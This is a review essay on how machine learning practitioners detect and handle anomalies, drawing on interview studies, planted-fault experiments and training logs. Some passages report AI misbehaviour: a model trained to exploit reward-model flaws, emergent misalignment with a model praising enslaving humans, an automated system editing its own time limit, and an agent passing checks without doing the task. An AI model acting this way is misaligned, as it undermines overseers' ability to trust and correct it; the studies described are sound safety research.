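Most of the bugs that engineers described to Shankar and colleagues were one of a kind. One engineer forgot to remove apostrophes from text, another found that the value used to fill gaps in the data had become corrupted, and a third discovered that half the entries in one data field had been missing for a "long time". But four engineers mentioned accidentally swapping the labels in a classification model, and three mentioned forgetting to set the random seeds that make training processes draw different random numbers.

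The symptoms were much more alike than the causes. Four engineers described models that scored well in testing and much worse immediately after release. To find the cause, engineers usually "sliced" the data, dividing it by customer or type of input to see where the errors concentrated, as six of the 18 described doing. An entirely new kind of bug can therefore still get attention if it produces a familiar symptom, but a problem that doesn't change the usual measurements is more likely to be missed.

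Teams don't always have time to investigate the problems they notice. Ten of the 18 engineers described a shared queue of bugs that was often longer than the team could clear. An engineer at a cybersecurity company looked further into the queue only after seeing "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers". This rule is reasonable for a busy team, but it gives common, trivial faults priority over rare, serious ones.

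Other teams had different rules. At a small language-processing company, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction. A manager at a self-driving car company said average accuracy was not enough, because the car must not hit pedestrians or cyclists. The company therefore collected specific scenarios and tested the model on each. The customer threshold was one engineer's practice, and we cannot tell from the study how common it is.

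### What engineers look for

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners to describe aloud how they would decide whether a model was ready for release. All of them got the same invented scenario, in which an intern had built the model to tell blind people what kind of room they were in, then left the company. They received the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some example images. The participants had all worked in industry or public organisations for at least three years, but their experience with computer vision ranged from a few models to more than four years of development.

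The researchers had built faults into the scenario. The intern had collected the training images from the web, where photographs of rooms tend to be bright and professional, but blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. The test images came from the same web collection, so the accuracy score could not reveal the mismatch. The images also contained misleading patterns, such as a television in every living room and in no other kind of room.

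Most participants started with the model's wrong answers. Only two, both in the most experienced group, worried about how well the model would work under changed conditions, such as darker pictures. Six worried that it might give wrong answers with high confidence. About three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience discussed searching for hidden faults only when the interviewer prompted them.

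The effect of prompting suggests that many participants had the relevant knowledge but not the habit of using it. This is weak evidence, though, because an interviewer's prompt also hints at the expected answer. A participant who agrees that hidden faults are important might still not look for them at work.

The least experienced participants often didn't know where to begin, and the idea of looking for faults that had not yet caused an error was new to them. The most experienced considered a wider range of problems but tended to follow a fixed order, starting with the model's design and the dataset's statistics and looking at the content of the images last. That order may save time on common faults, but several of the faults planted in this scenario were visible in the images. Less experienced participants turned to the data sooner, partly because they knew less about changing the model.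 With only four people in the least experienced group and seven in the most experienced, the study cannot show which approach finds more faults.

Only three participants described testing their explanation of a problem before acting on it. One, who suspected that the model was recognising kitchens by the colour white, would cover everything in the picture that wasn't white and see whether the model became more confident. Most participants would instead change something, retrain the model and see whether the score improved. A better score is a reason to keep the change, but it doesn't prove that the explanation was right.

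Participants sometimes stopped calling an output an error once they understood what had caused it. One experienced participant said that after understanding why the model had called a kitchen a dining room, "I no longer consider it an error". Another tolerated mistakes that people might also make. This can be sensible, because some rooms are ambiguous, but a fault that is easy to understand can still harm the person using the system.

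None of the participants had learned a process for handling failures in a formal course; they had picked up their methods from colleagues, reading and practice. If training does give machine learning practitioners blind spots, these findings are a reason to study what practitioners learn on the job as well as in their degrees.

### Small test sets and outside users

For *Angler*, Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners at Apple for 30 to 45 minutes each. They found that practitioners who suspect a particular fault build small, targeted collections of examples, called challenge sets, to estimate what the error is, how far it extends and how much it affects users. For example, an engineer who learns that a photo app has mislabelled a dog in the snow might collect fifty similar pictures. If the app gets most of them wrong, the engineer would usually add more such pictures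 to the training data.

Someone has to suspect a fault before they can build a challenge set for it. The Apple practitioners got their suspicions from user reports, from discussions with specialists, and from comparing the training data with what users did. One data scientist showed an app to other people, who discovered that it always put pictures containing hands into the same category, often wrongly. The team's tests had missed this because the training and test images contained the same false connection.

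User reports are also incomplete. One practitioner noted that filing a report takes effort and willingness. People who use a translation app for a language they can't read may not know that anything is wrong. The app's developers have a similar problem because they don't speak every language it supports.

Robertson and colleagues built a tool to help with this and tried it with seven machine translation practitioners, who had to divide an imaginary budget for human translators. Reading actual sentences as well as summary statistics helped them form more interesting and user-focused hypotheses. The test was small and run by the tool's designers, but it gives some reason to doubt the habit of the experts in the room-recognition study, who left the raw examples until last.

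### Deciding whose problem it is

Several groups may have to agree on what went wrong. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about how they explain their models' behaviour. They distinguish model builders, consumers who use the model's output, and "breakers" who look for problems using their knowledge of the subject, the product or the law. One person can have more than one of these roles. Explaining a model involved a good deal of negotiation between the groups.

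A lead data scientist described a fault that could have come from the model or the surrounding software. The data scientist said the "grueling part" was finding out which was at fault and then getting the right people to fix it. The label an anomaly receives therefore also determines who has to fix it. If it seems unclear which of two teams is responsible, each has a reason to leave the problem to the other.

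When a domain expert disagrees with a model's output, someone must decide which is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that machine learning specialists based this judgement partly on their own sense of the correct answer. A specialist may therefore classify a valid objection as the user's misunderstanding. But a data scientist in healthcare said that talking to people in other roles had revealed badly coded inputs and inputs with too much influence, and had sometimes led to a discovery.

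Explanations can also reduce later scrutiny. One data scientist in banking spent years gaining the trust of internal auditors and legal staff by giving them information about his models. Their trust gave his team more freedom in choosing models and eased the monitoring requirements. He presented this as an achievement, and the trust may well have been deserved, but a team's good record with known risks doesn't show auditors how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

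*Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020) draws on six months of ethnographic fieldwork with a corporate data science team. The people on the project negotiated what the system should do and how to judge whether it worked, using existing technologies as reference points. Business goals also affected their judgement. If the standard for "working" is negotiable, a team can come to accept a surprising output without changing the model. Fieldwork can record these negotiations as they happen, while an interview after the project might record only the final standard.

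### From symptom to closure

Teams often repair a service before they understand what went wrong. At the small language-processing company, a model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which people spell in many ways. Correcting the training data would have taken a lot of work, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Other engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed filtered out unwanted replies from a chatbot or went back to an earlier version of a model. Some retrained their models every day. These measures keep a product running, but they can remove the evidence needed to find the cause.

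Practitioners tend to leave filters in place. An engineer working on recommender systems said it was too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else would break.

Together, the studies suggest a six-step process, though none describes all of it. The last column of the table is an inference about where a new kind of problem could be missed or dropped.

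| Step | Usual practice | How a new kind of problem can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Someone sees an alert, a complaint or a fall in the score | It does not affect anything the team measures |
| Reproduction | The team collects similar cases and runs the model on them | Nobody knows which cases count as similar |
| Slicing | Engineers compare error rates across customers or types of input | The affected cases are few, or spread across several groups |
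| Attribution | People decide whether the data, model, software or user is at fault | It resembles a known fault, or no team thinks it is theirs |
| Fix or workaround | The team retrains the model, adds data, restores an old version or adds a filter | The symptom disappears but the cause remains |
| Closure | Performance returns to an agreed level | The agreed level does not cover the problem |

The evidence is strongest for the first row. Test scores looked normal despite the hands in the photo app and the mismatched pictures in the room-recognition scenario. The last row follows from a practice that four engineers described to Shankar and colleagues, in which their organisations set minimum performance standards, such as 95 percent accuracy for an image classifier. Under that standard, a system below 95 percent counts as broken, but a team has no reason to investigate a new problem that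 leaves accuracy at 96 percent.

### Learned paranoia

Six of the 18 engineers told Shankar and colleagues that they had become more suspicious of their models during testing after repeatedly chasing unusual bugs in live systems. This does not fit the idea that experience dulls attention. The researchers call the suspicion "paranoia" and suggest that it may be a way of coping.

The manager at the self-driving car company gave the fullest account. Because faults in machine learning code often make the model slightly worse without crashing the program or failing a test, the manager thought engineers need to be paranoid when they write it. In one case that Shankar and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, a large change to the training code accidentally swapped two variables, but training accuracy was high. A colleague happened to notice the error while reading the code, and the manager could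 think of no other way the team would have found it. Shankar and colleagues also list this manager among four engineers who did code reviews mainly to follow good practice and did not find them very useful.

Learning that a fault can pass every check made these engineers less willing to take a good test result as proof that nothing was wrong. Their accounts suggest that going through many failures does not always make people complacent.

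The same interviews contain clear examples of habituation. The engineer working on recommender systems said people typically ignore most alerts, and that about 90 percent of alerts do not need immediate action. In years of work, only one had been serious enough to make someone get up at night. Other engineers described colleagues being bombarded with alerts, and Shankar and colleagues warn that people who silence them may miss real drops in performance.

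What engineers learn from experience seems to depend on the feedback they get. They learn to distrust clean results after a fault slips through, and to distrust alerts after hundreds of false alarms. One person can learn both, as with a manager at an advertising company who was among the six who described paranoia and who also described the team's fatigue with alerts. Whether experience dulls attention in general may therefore be too broad a question.

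At the advertising company, new engineers panicked during their first two periods on call because they didn't know where to look. The company had them shadow a colleague until they knew the patterns. In signal detection terms, they probably started with a low criterion and raised it as they learned. Shankar and colleagues interpret the change as a skill. They report that seasoned engineers preferred to read and filter the alerts themselves, because they could learn something about the state of the system even from a false alarm. The interpretation is plausible, but nobody counted how many real problems the seasoned engineers caught or missed.

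The company was also developing a model to reduce the number of alerts. It would use how often engineers had acted on earlier alerts of the same type to decide whether to show a new one. This should save time as long as each type of alert stays about as reliable as before. But a new problem may set off a type of alert that has nearly always been false, and the model would then be likely to hide the alert.

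The evidence for learned paranoia is limited, partly because the 2024 paper's sample included no newcomers. Nine participants had five to ten years of experience and nine had ten to fifteen. Each group included three of the six who described paranoia, so this small sample gives no sign that paranoia grows or fades with time among people with at least five years' experience. The sample also cannot show how experienced practitioners differ from beginners. Paranoia may also reflect selection rather than learning, since careful people may be more likely to stay in jobs that involve maintaining live systems.

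The figure of six is also uncertain. Paranoia came up in open conversations, and the other twelve engineers may have felt the same without mentioning it. Engineers who worry about hidden bugs may also still skip checks before a deadline. Three engineers, including two of the six, were cited for the point that many model developers ignore good software practices because they slow down experiments.

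The most important gap is in what these engineers suspect. Their stories are about swapped variables and bad data, which are rightly called bugs. An engineer who has learned from such cases may quickly notice that something is wrong but assume that the cause is another bug. This engineer might respond to The AI Scientist's change to its own time limit by locking the file and closing the ticket. That would be a good repair, but nobody would have asked what other limits the system might change.

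The interviews are therefore evidence against the simple claim that experience makes practitioners complacent. They do not show whether suspicion learned from ordinary bugs helps with new kinds of risk.

### Good surprises and bad ones

The swapped variables were hard to find partly because the model appeared to be doing well. Several other findings suggest that practitioners examine disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues said that once a model reaches 99.9 percent accuracy, they stop looking at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. A few participants did not count a model's use of irrelevant features as an error if its answers were correct.

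The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed typically discovered data leakage after release, when the model had already made several wrong predictions. Until then, they had accepted a test score that was too good. Automatic monitoring can reinforce the habit of accepting such results, because a typical alert fires when performance falls, not when it rises unexpectedly.

Something similar happens outside technical teams. The data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that when a model denies a loan, the sales staff want to know why, often even more than the customer does. He did not describe similar curiosity about approved loans, although an approval can also be a mistake.

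This asymmetry can distort a team's results even if everyone is honest. Suppose that bugs affect twenty experiments, raising the score in ten and lowering it in the other ten. If the team investigates every disappointing result and accepts every pleasing one, it will fix the ten bugs that lowered scores and keep the ten that raised them, making its work look better than it is.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compiled reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined several papers on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed older statistical methods. The original researchers and their reviewers had accepted these results, but once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

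That is to be expected if people check good results less carefully, but it does not show how often they fail to check. A team that finds a leak before publication corrects its score, so the leak does not appear in a list of faulty papers. Leakage also usually makes results look better, so a list of leakage errors will mostly contain inflated results, however carefully people check the others.

It is also unclear whether people trust these results because they wanted them or because they expected them. Someone who believes complex models are superior will not be surprised when one outperforms a simpler one. In the invented hospital case, the team wanted a higher score but did not expect it, and they immediately suspected a mistake. A fair test would give engineers scores equally far above and below their expectations, then compare how much they check each kind.

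Some practitioners examine good results too. One experienced participant in the room-recognition study considered 80 percent accuracy a fair start, but wanted to see whether the model had "truly learned something". Another looked at the best and worst predictions. Others used saliency maps as a final check on a model they already considered good. Checking good results less closely than bad ones seems to be a common tendency that a routine can counteract, such as having someone inspect a sample of correct answers before every release.

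### Building on language models

Most of these interviews describe an earlier kind of work. Shankar and colleagues finished theirs before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and their participants often had a correct answer to compare with the model's prediction, even if it arrived two weeks late. A team that uses a language model to write replies to customers may have no single correct answer.

Parnin and colleagues (2023), in *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, interviewed 26 professional software engineers who were adding AI assistants to products. They described difficulties at every stage, and the work strained their existing development practices. One reason is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes failures harder to reproduce. A failure that does not recur on the second attempt may still affect one customer in fifty.

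In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine industry practitioners who were evaluating the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but grading it changed their ideas about what the criteria should be. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so the practitioners could not have written a complete list in advance.

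Criteria drift could help a team notice a new kind of problem, because someone who reads enough output may recognise a fault that no test covered. It could also lead people to accept output they would have rejected at first. The study shows that standards change while people work, but it was too short to show whether they become stricter or more lenient over time.

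## Experiments on whether practitioners notice faults

Experimenters can plant a fault in a model and count how many people miss it, which interviewers cannot do. Most experiments of this kind with machine learning practitioners were designed to evaluate interpretability tools, which show how a model's inputs influence its output, so their measurement of noticing is largely incidental. Several include only faulty models, so researchers cannot count false alarms or separate participants' ability to tell faulty models from sound ones (sensitivity) from their readiness to report a fault (criterion).

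### Problems that people saw and accepted

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about the problems they commonly meet. They then recruited 11 participants, who had spent an average of two years in their current roles, through a mailing list at a large technology company. They gave each participant one of two interpretability tools and a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted four faults in the data, and two of their questions raised further problems.

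| What the researchers did | Participants who found the problem (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Split federal employees into three categories that mean the same thing | 1 |
| Included education twice, in different formats | 3 |
| Grouped weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 |
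| Asked how to improve the model, given only 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

The group had 44 chances to find the four planted faults and did so 11 times, or a quarter of the time. They did far better on the last two problems, finding 18 out of a possible 22. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference, because asking whether a model from 1994 would still work today suggests that it might not.

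The figure of a quarter may overstate how often practitioners notice faults, because other questions directed participants to the affected data, for example by asking how age related to income, and the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. But the dataset was unfamiliar to the participants, who might have found more faults in data they handled every day.

Some participants saw the oddity and accepted it. One noticed that being 38 seemed to raise income more than any other age, was not sure why, and decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with the tool and concluded, "All's good!" The agreement was weak evidence that the data were sound, because the test and the tool both used the altered ages. Both participants had already examined the ages, so a better display of the same numbers might not have helped them.

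Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found a similar gap between seeing a problem and acting on it. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. Participants played quality testers at a company that sells models for recognising dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's answers and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend selling the model.

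One of the five test conditions used a sound model on dog breeds it had learned. In three faulty conditions, the model was shown breeds it had never learned, had been trained on random labels, or had its last layer scrambled. Participants rejected the model in all three, mainly because its answers were wrong, which someone who knows the breeds can see without a saliency map.

The last model had learned to rely on backgrounds. In its training pictures, every chihuahua appeared against a blue sky and every pug on a highway. The test pictures had the same backgrounds, so participants could no longer rely on wrong answers to spot the fault. For each type of saliency map, most participants said it did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet they did not reject this model as clearly as the other faulty ones, and some recommended it.

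Participants also rated a sound model, so their ratings give some indication of whether they could tell it from a faulty one. With two of the three types of saliency map, the average rating was about 3.8 for the sound model and between 2.0 and 2.4 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With the third type, the faulty model was rated slightly higher than the sound one, at 3.05 against 2.81. The paper's summary that people failed to identify defective models using these displays seems too harsh for the first two types. But every participant saw saliency maps, so the study can't show how much the maps helped. Some participants may have noticed, without help from the maps, that all the chihuahuas had the same sky behind them.

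### Experience and willingness to approve

To reach more people, Kaur and colleagues ran an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half of them saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated the model just as ready for use. Across the whole survey, 18 percent gave the model a low rating for readiness, 14 percent were neutral, and the remaining two thirds or so thought it was ready.

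When the researchers asked participants what the score on each type of chart meant, about half showed no understanding of it, and fewer than 6 percent gave a fully accurate answer. Kaur and colleagues do not report how many people both misread a chart and approved the model, but the overlap is unlikely to be small given these proportions.

Participants with more years of machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and gave lower readiness ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that experience makes people complacent, and it fits the "paranoia" that some engineers described in interviews. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was weak (−0.27), so experience accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in confidence, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

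The survey cannot show whether the experienced participants were better at detecting faults. Every model in it was trained on the altered data, so these participants may have given lower ratings just because they were more willing to object.

Individual answers also varied a lot. A participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in a rearranged display. Most participants relied on intuition from earlier projects when they gave high ratings. One wrote that the performance figures looked good and that, based on experience with such figures, they would deploy the model and see if it worked. Experience can give people a reason to skip the inspection, even if experienced people are more critical on average.

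### Faults that people do not suspect

A second study by the same group is the best available test of whether people notice something unexpected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 200 participants into two groups and warned only one group that a model might rely on spurious signals. About half of all participants had trained a machine learning model before.

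The task was again to judge models that recognise dog breeds. The researchers tested each model by adding a spurious signal, such as a small text tag, to images it had assigned to classes other than the one associated with that signal. A model counted as faulty if more than 85 percent of the images switched to the associated class. It counted as sound only if fewer than 10 percent switched, whichever signal and class they tested.

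Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a saliency map, a score for how much the model relied on a named concept, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
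|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants received no warning, every group's median rating of the faulty model was neutral or higher. People who saw only predictions recommended the faulty model as readily as the sound one. Saliency maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by one point, to neutral.

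Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that only participants who were given concept scores and warned to watch for spurious signals rejected the faulty model. But the warning also lowered this group's median rating of the sound model by one point, so the gap between the two models stayed the same. The warning seems to have made participants stricter about both models without clearly improving their ability to tell them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and the full distribution of answers might show a small improvement.

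Part of the difficulty is that concept-scoring tools are good for confirming a suspected fault but help little when nobody suspects one. Someone has to choose a concept and collect examples of it before the tool can produce a score. A radiologist who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's name tag can test for the tag, but one who checks only the scores for wrist bones and finger joints won't find the problem.

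Saliency maps can also cause false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog pictures with a tag, maps from the simplest method scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it ignored the tag. Anyone who trusted these maps would have suspected the sound model at least as much as the faulty one, and training would not have helped, because the maps didn't show which model relied on the tag.

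*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on a common scale, where a high score would mean that an explanation contains useful information about the fault. But only a study of people can show whether a busy engineer would notice that information.

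The unwarned condition is also an imperfect stand-in for a new kind of risk. The participants did not know about the particular tag, but many who had trained a model would have heard of spurious correlations. The experiment therefore tests whether people recognise a new example of a known fault without being told to look for it, rather than whether they recognise a fault that belongs to no category they know. The main results also pool participants who had trained a model with those who had not.

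### When someone points to the right place

People do much better when a tool has already located the problem. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) gave 14 practitioners at Microsoft a tool that looks for visual features whose presence or absence goes with a higher error rate in an image classifier. The tool shows examples of each feature and highlights where it appears. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier was wrong about 21 percent of the time when it labelled a dog a Rhodesian ridgeback, and 32 percent of the time when the tool also detected little sign of a collar in the picture.

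In one-hour sessions, each participant examined two groups of images. All 14 could describe the relevant features in at least one group, and 10 could in both. They identified several surprising spurious correlations. One said that a feature the classifier used for seat belts looked like "a hair detector".

These practitioners could clearly recognise a strange correlation when they saw one, but the tool had picked out most of the correlations for them, and the researchers asked directly whether each feature was necessary or spurious. The study had no planted faults and no group working without the tool, so it can't show how many problems the participants missed or how often they objected to a harmless feature.

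The tool also depends on the model making mistakes, so it would be of little use when the test pictures have the same misleading backgrounds as the training data. This was roughly the situation in the 2020 dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where people hesitated most.

A 2025 exercise led by Anthropic researchers used a much less familiar fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, documents in its training data claimed that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

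Three teams uncovered the objective. They had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they combined data searches, interpretability methods and conversations designed to expose odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. Its limited access seems the most likely reason, but a comparison of three teams with one cannot rule out differences in skill or luck.

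The result is encouraging because the hidden objective was unlike an ordinary bug. But the teams knew they were looking for concerning behaviour and its cause, so they had reason to pursue oddities that an engineer might ignore in ordinary work. The training data also contained documents describing the supposed flaws, which would not exist for a fault that arose by accident. The teams did not examine a model without a hidden objective under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether they would have wrongly reported one.

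### Predicting a result and noticing it

Another way to test practitioners is to ask what they expect before they see a result. Betley and colleagues did this for their 2025 study of emergent misalignment, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. They trained a language model to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans and expressing admiration for Nazi leaders.

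Before releasing the study, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking in advance was sensible because people who already know a result often feel that they would have foreseen it.

This does not show that experts are blind to new risks, because someone who fails to predict an event may still notice it easily. A doctor may not expect a particular patient to be allergic to penicillin, but will recognise the rash immediately. Likewise, a researcher who would never have guessed that training a model on bad code makes it praise Nazis would hardly overlook such praise in its answers. As Kuhn argued, a confident expectation can even make surprises easier to notice.

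The two abilities also need different tests. To measure prediction, an experimenter collects probabilities for many possible results and compares them with what happens, instead of counting hits and false alarms. A single surprising result is weak evidence of how well someone predicts. If an expert gives each of a hundred unlikely results a 3 percent chance, about three of them should occur.

Failing to predict a fault can still lead people to miss it, because expectations influence what they look at. If nobody thinks that training on insecure code could affect a model's other answers, a team may test only the model's code before release and never see the disturbing answers. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while doing other research. Their colleagues' surprise suggests that few people would have designed a test for it.

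The survey does not show that professional training caused the surprise, because it did not put the same list to people outside the field. Some outsiders might have found the result less surprising, perhaps because they assume that an AI taught to do one bad thing will do others. That assumption would have been right here, but it would also lead them to make false predictions about the many narrow forms of training that have no such effect.

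### When software looks first

Many practitioners now ask an AI assistant to inspect a problem before they do. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students with basic machine learning knowledge an hour to repair a faulty program with help from ChatGPT. The program used the same kind of census income data as the study by Kaur and colleagues.

The researchers had introduced three faults into the program. They set no limit on the model's complexity, which caused overfitting. They divided the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first, so the two sets differed. The data also contained far fewer people with high incomes than with low incomes, and the program did not correct for this. The participants knew the program was faulty but not how many faults it had.

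Every participant found one problem and at least tried to repair it, four solved two, and two solved all three. The researchers tested the repaired models on new data, using a standard score that combines two kinds of accuracy. The original faulty program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The participants' models scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one person made the model much worse.

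Participants' final scores correlated strongly with their scores on a short machine learning quiz they took beforehand (r = 0.93), but not with how much experience they said they had. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference suggests that self-reported experience may be a poor measure of training.

When the participants asked ChatGPT a broad question, such as what was wrong with the code, it sometimes listed more than ten possible problems, and they struggled to pick out the ones that mattered. It behaved much like an observer with a very low criterion for reporting faults, raising so many alarms that some were bound to be right. This left the participants to tell real faults from harmless suggestions, which requires knowledge that beginners lack.

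ChatGPT could also reinforce a mistaken idea. When participants asked for code to rescale the model's inputs, which this type of model doesn't need, ChatGPT supplied it without questioning the plan. Participants who directed the conversation with specific questions tended to do better than those who followed ChatGPT's suggestions, and four of the five top scorers directed at least half of their exchanges. This may be because participants who knew more both asked better questions and scored higher. The study used a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how many faults a current one would miss.

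In *Who's the Leader?*, a person still saw the program and its results, but automated research systems can remove that step too. *Agon*, the June 2026 paper about the robot-control program that never touched its target object, describes a system that had gone through thousands of rounds of work in more than ten scientific fields. No human wrote any of its code. People choose the topics, set the standards, and can stop any piece of work.

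The system pairs each agent that produces something with a critic that starts afresh and, where possible, runs on a different model. The critic checks the work against an explicit standard. This should catch many errors, but a standard that requires only a completed run would not have caught the robot's failure. Somebody would have had to specify that the robot must reach the object, which most people would consider too obvious to mention.

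When software screens results first, even an observant engineer sees only what the software reports. Suppose an agent reports 60 percent of the real anomalies in its work and the engineer recognises 80 percent of those. Together they catch 48 percent, and training the engineer further could raise this to 60 percent at most. A team might do better by having someone read a random sample of the raw results.

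The Agon paper is one team's account of its own system, so it can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. *InquiTree* is closer to a controlled test of agents. Neither includes human researchers doing the same work, so it is unclear whether people would have missed fewer anomalies.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments was designed to test whether training dulls attention to new risks, and each lacks something such a test would need.

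| Study | Did people also judge a sound model? | Did they know of a possible fault? | Did the study compare levels of experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in an unplanned analysis |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | No | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Half of them did | Not in the main results |
| Singla and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Marks and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
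| Bo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, but with only eight people |

Psychologists have run related experiments on doctors, chess players and students, but the results may not carry over to machine learning. A direct test would compare trained practitioners with people who know enough to read a model's output but have not worked in the field. Both groups would examine models with familiar faults, such as data leakage, models with unfamiliar faults that the researchers had invented, and sound models that looked just as strange. The researchers would not warn either group about the faults, and would calculate sensitivity and criterion for each group and each kind of fault.

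The experiment would need far more people than most of these studies had. If each person judged only one faulty model, it would take about 170 people per group to detect a drop from 50 to 35 percent in the share who noticed the fault. If training sharpens attention to known problems at the expense of new ones, the practitioners should show clearly higher sensitivity than the comparison group on the familiar faults, but equal or lower sensitivity on the invented ones.

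## What logs and incident reports show about the response to warnings

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by rejecting a model. In a company, stopping work costs money and several people share the decision. Logbooks and incident reports record what practitioners did under those conditions, and sometimes what they called the problem. Engineers write a logbook as they work, so it includes problems that never became serious. Companies usually write incident reports because something went badly wrong, and by then the writers know which warnings mattered.

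### Jumps in training loss

When engineers train a large language model, the training loss should fall slowly over weeks. Sometimes it jumps within a few steps, and in bad cases it doesn't recover. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a model that always gives that piece a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

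In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion adjustable settings, and published its engineers' logbook. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (2022), by Zhang, Roller and colleagues, describes about two months of training on 992 processors. Hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss diverged, the engineers returned to a copy of the model saved before the divergence, lowered the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the model) and resumed training. They noticed that divergence coincided with unusually large values in the model's last layer, and they used this to choose restart points. This remedy worked, although they had no settled explanation for the divergence.

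Google's engineers had similar trouble with PaLM, a model about three times as large. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the loss jumped about 20 times at irregular intervals, which had not happened with smaller versions. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss did not jump again at the same point.

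To test whether the skipped batches contained bad data, the team trained on them starting from a different saved copy of the model, and saw no jump. They concluded that a jump required both particular data and a particular state of the model. They did not find a more principled remedy because experiments on the largest model cost too much.

Later work has explained some of these jumps. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog and colleagues (2023) argue that Adam, a standard method for calculating each training step, can enter a state in which it takes large steps almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss. They call the resulting divergence an artifact of the method. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two known kinds of instability in small models by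 raising the learning rate. Remedies developed for large models also worked on the small ones, so researchers could study these instabilities with less computing power.

The Allen Institute for AI reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2024) that jumps were more common on batches containing long repeated sequences. Filtering out these sequences made jumps rarer but did not eliminate them. This is compatible with Google's result, since the same data may cause a jump only when the model is in a vulnerable state.

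In Chinn and Brewer's scheme, the teams at Meta and Google held the anomaly in abeyance. This was sound engineering because a failed remedy would soon have shown up in the loss, and the main harm would have been wasted computing time. The Google team had also tested the most obvious explanation, and both teams published what they did, which gave other researchers a problem to work on.

A workaround is more likely to hide a problem if it removes the symptom from the only measure anyone watches. It is also harder to justify if a mistake would harm people outside the team. A chatbot filter that blocks one offensive phrase can have both faults, because complaints about that phrase stop while the model keeps insulting users in other words.

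### GPT-4o and flattery

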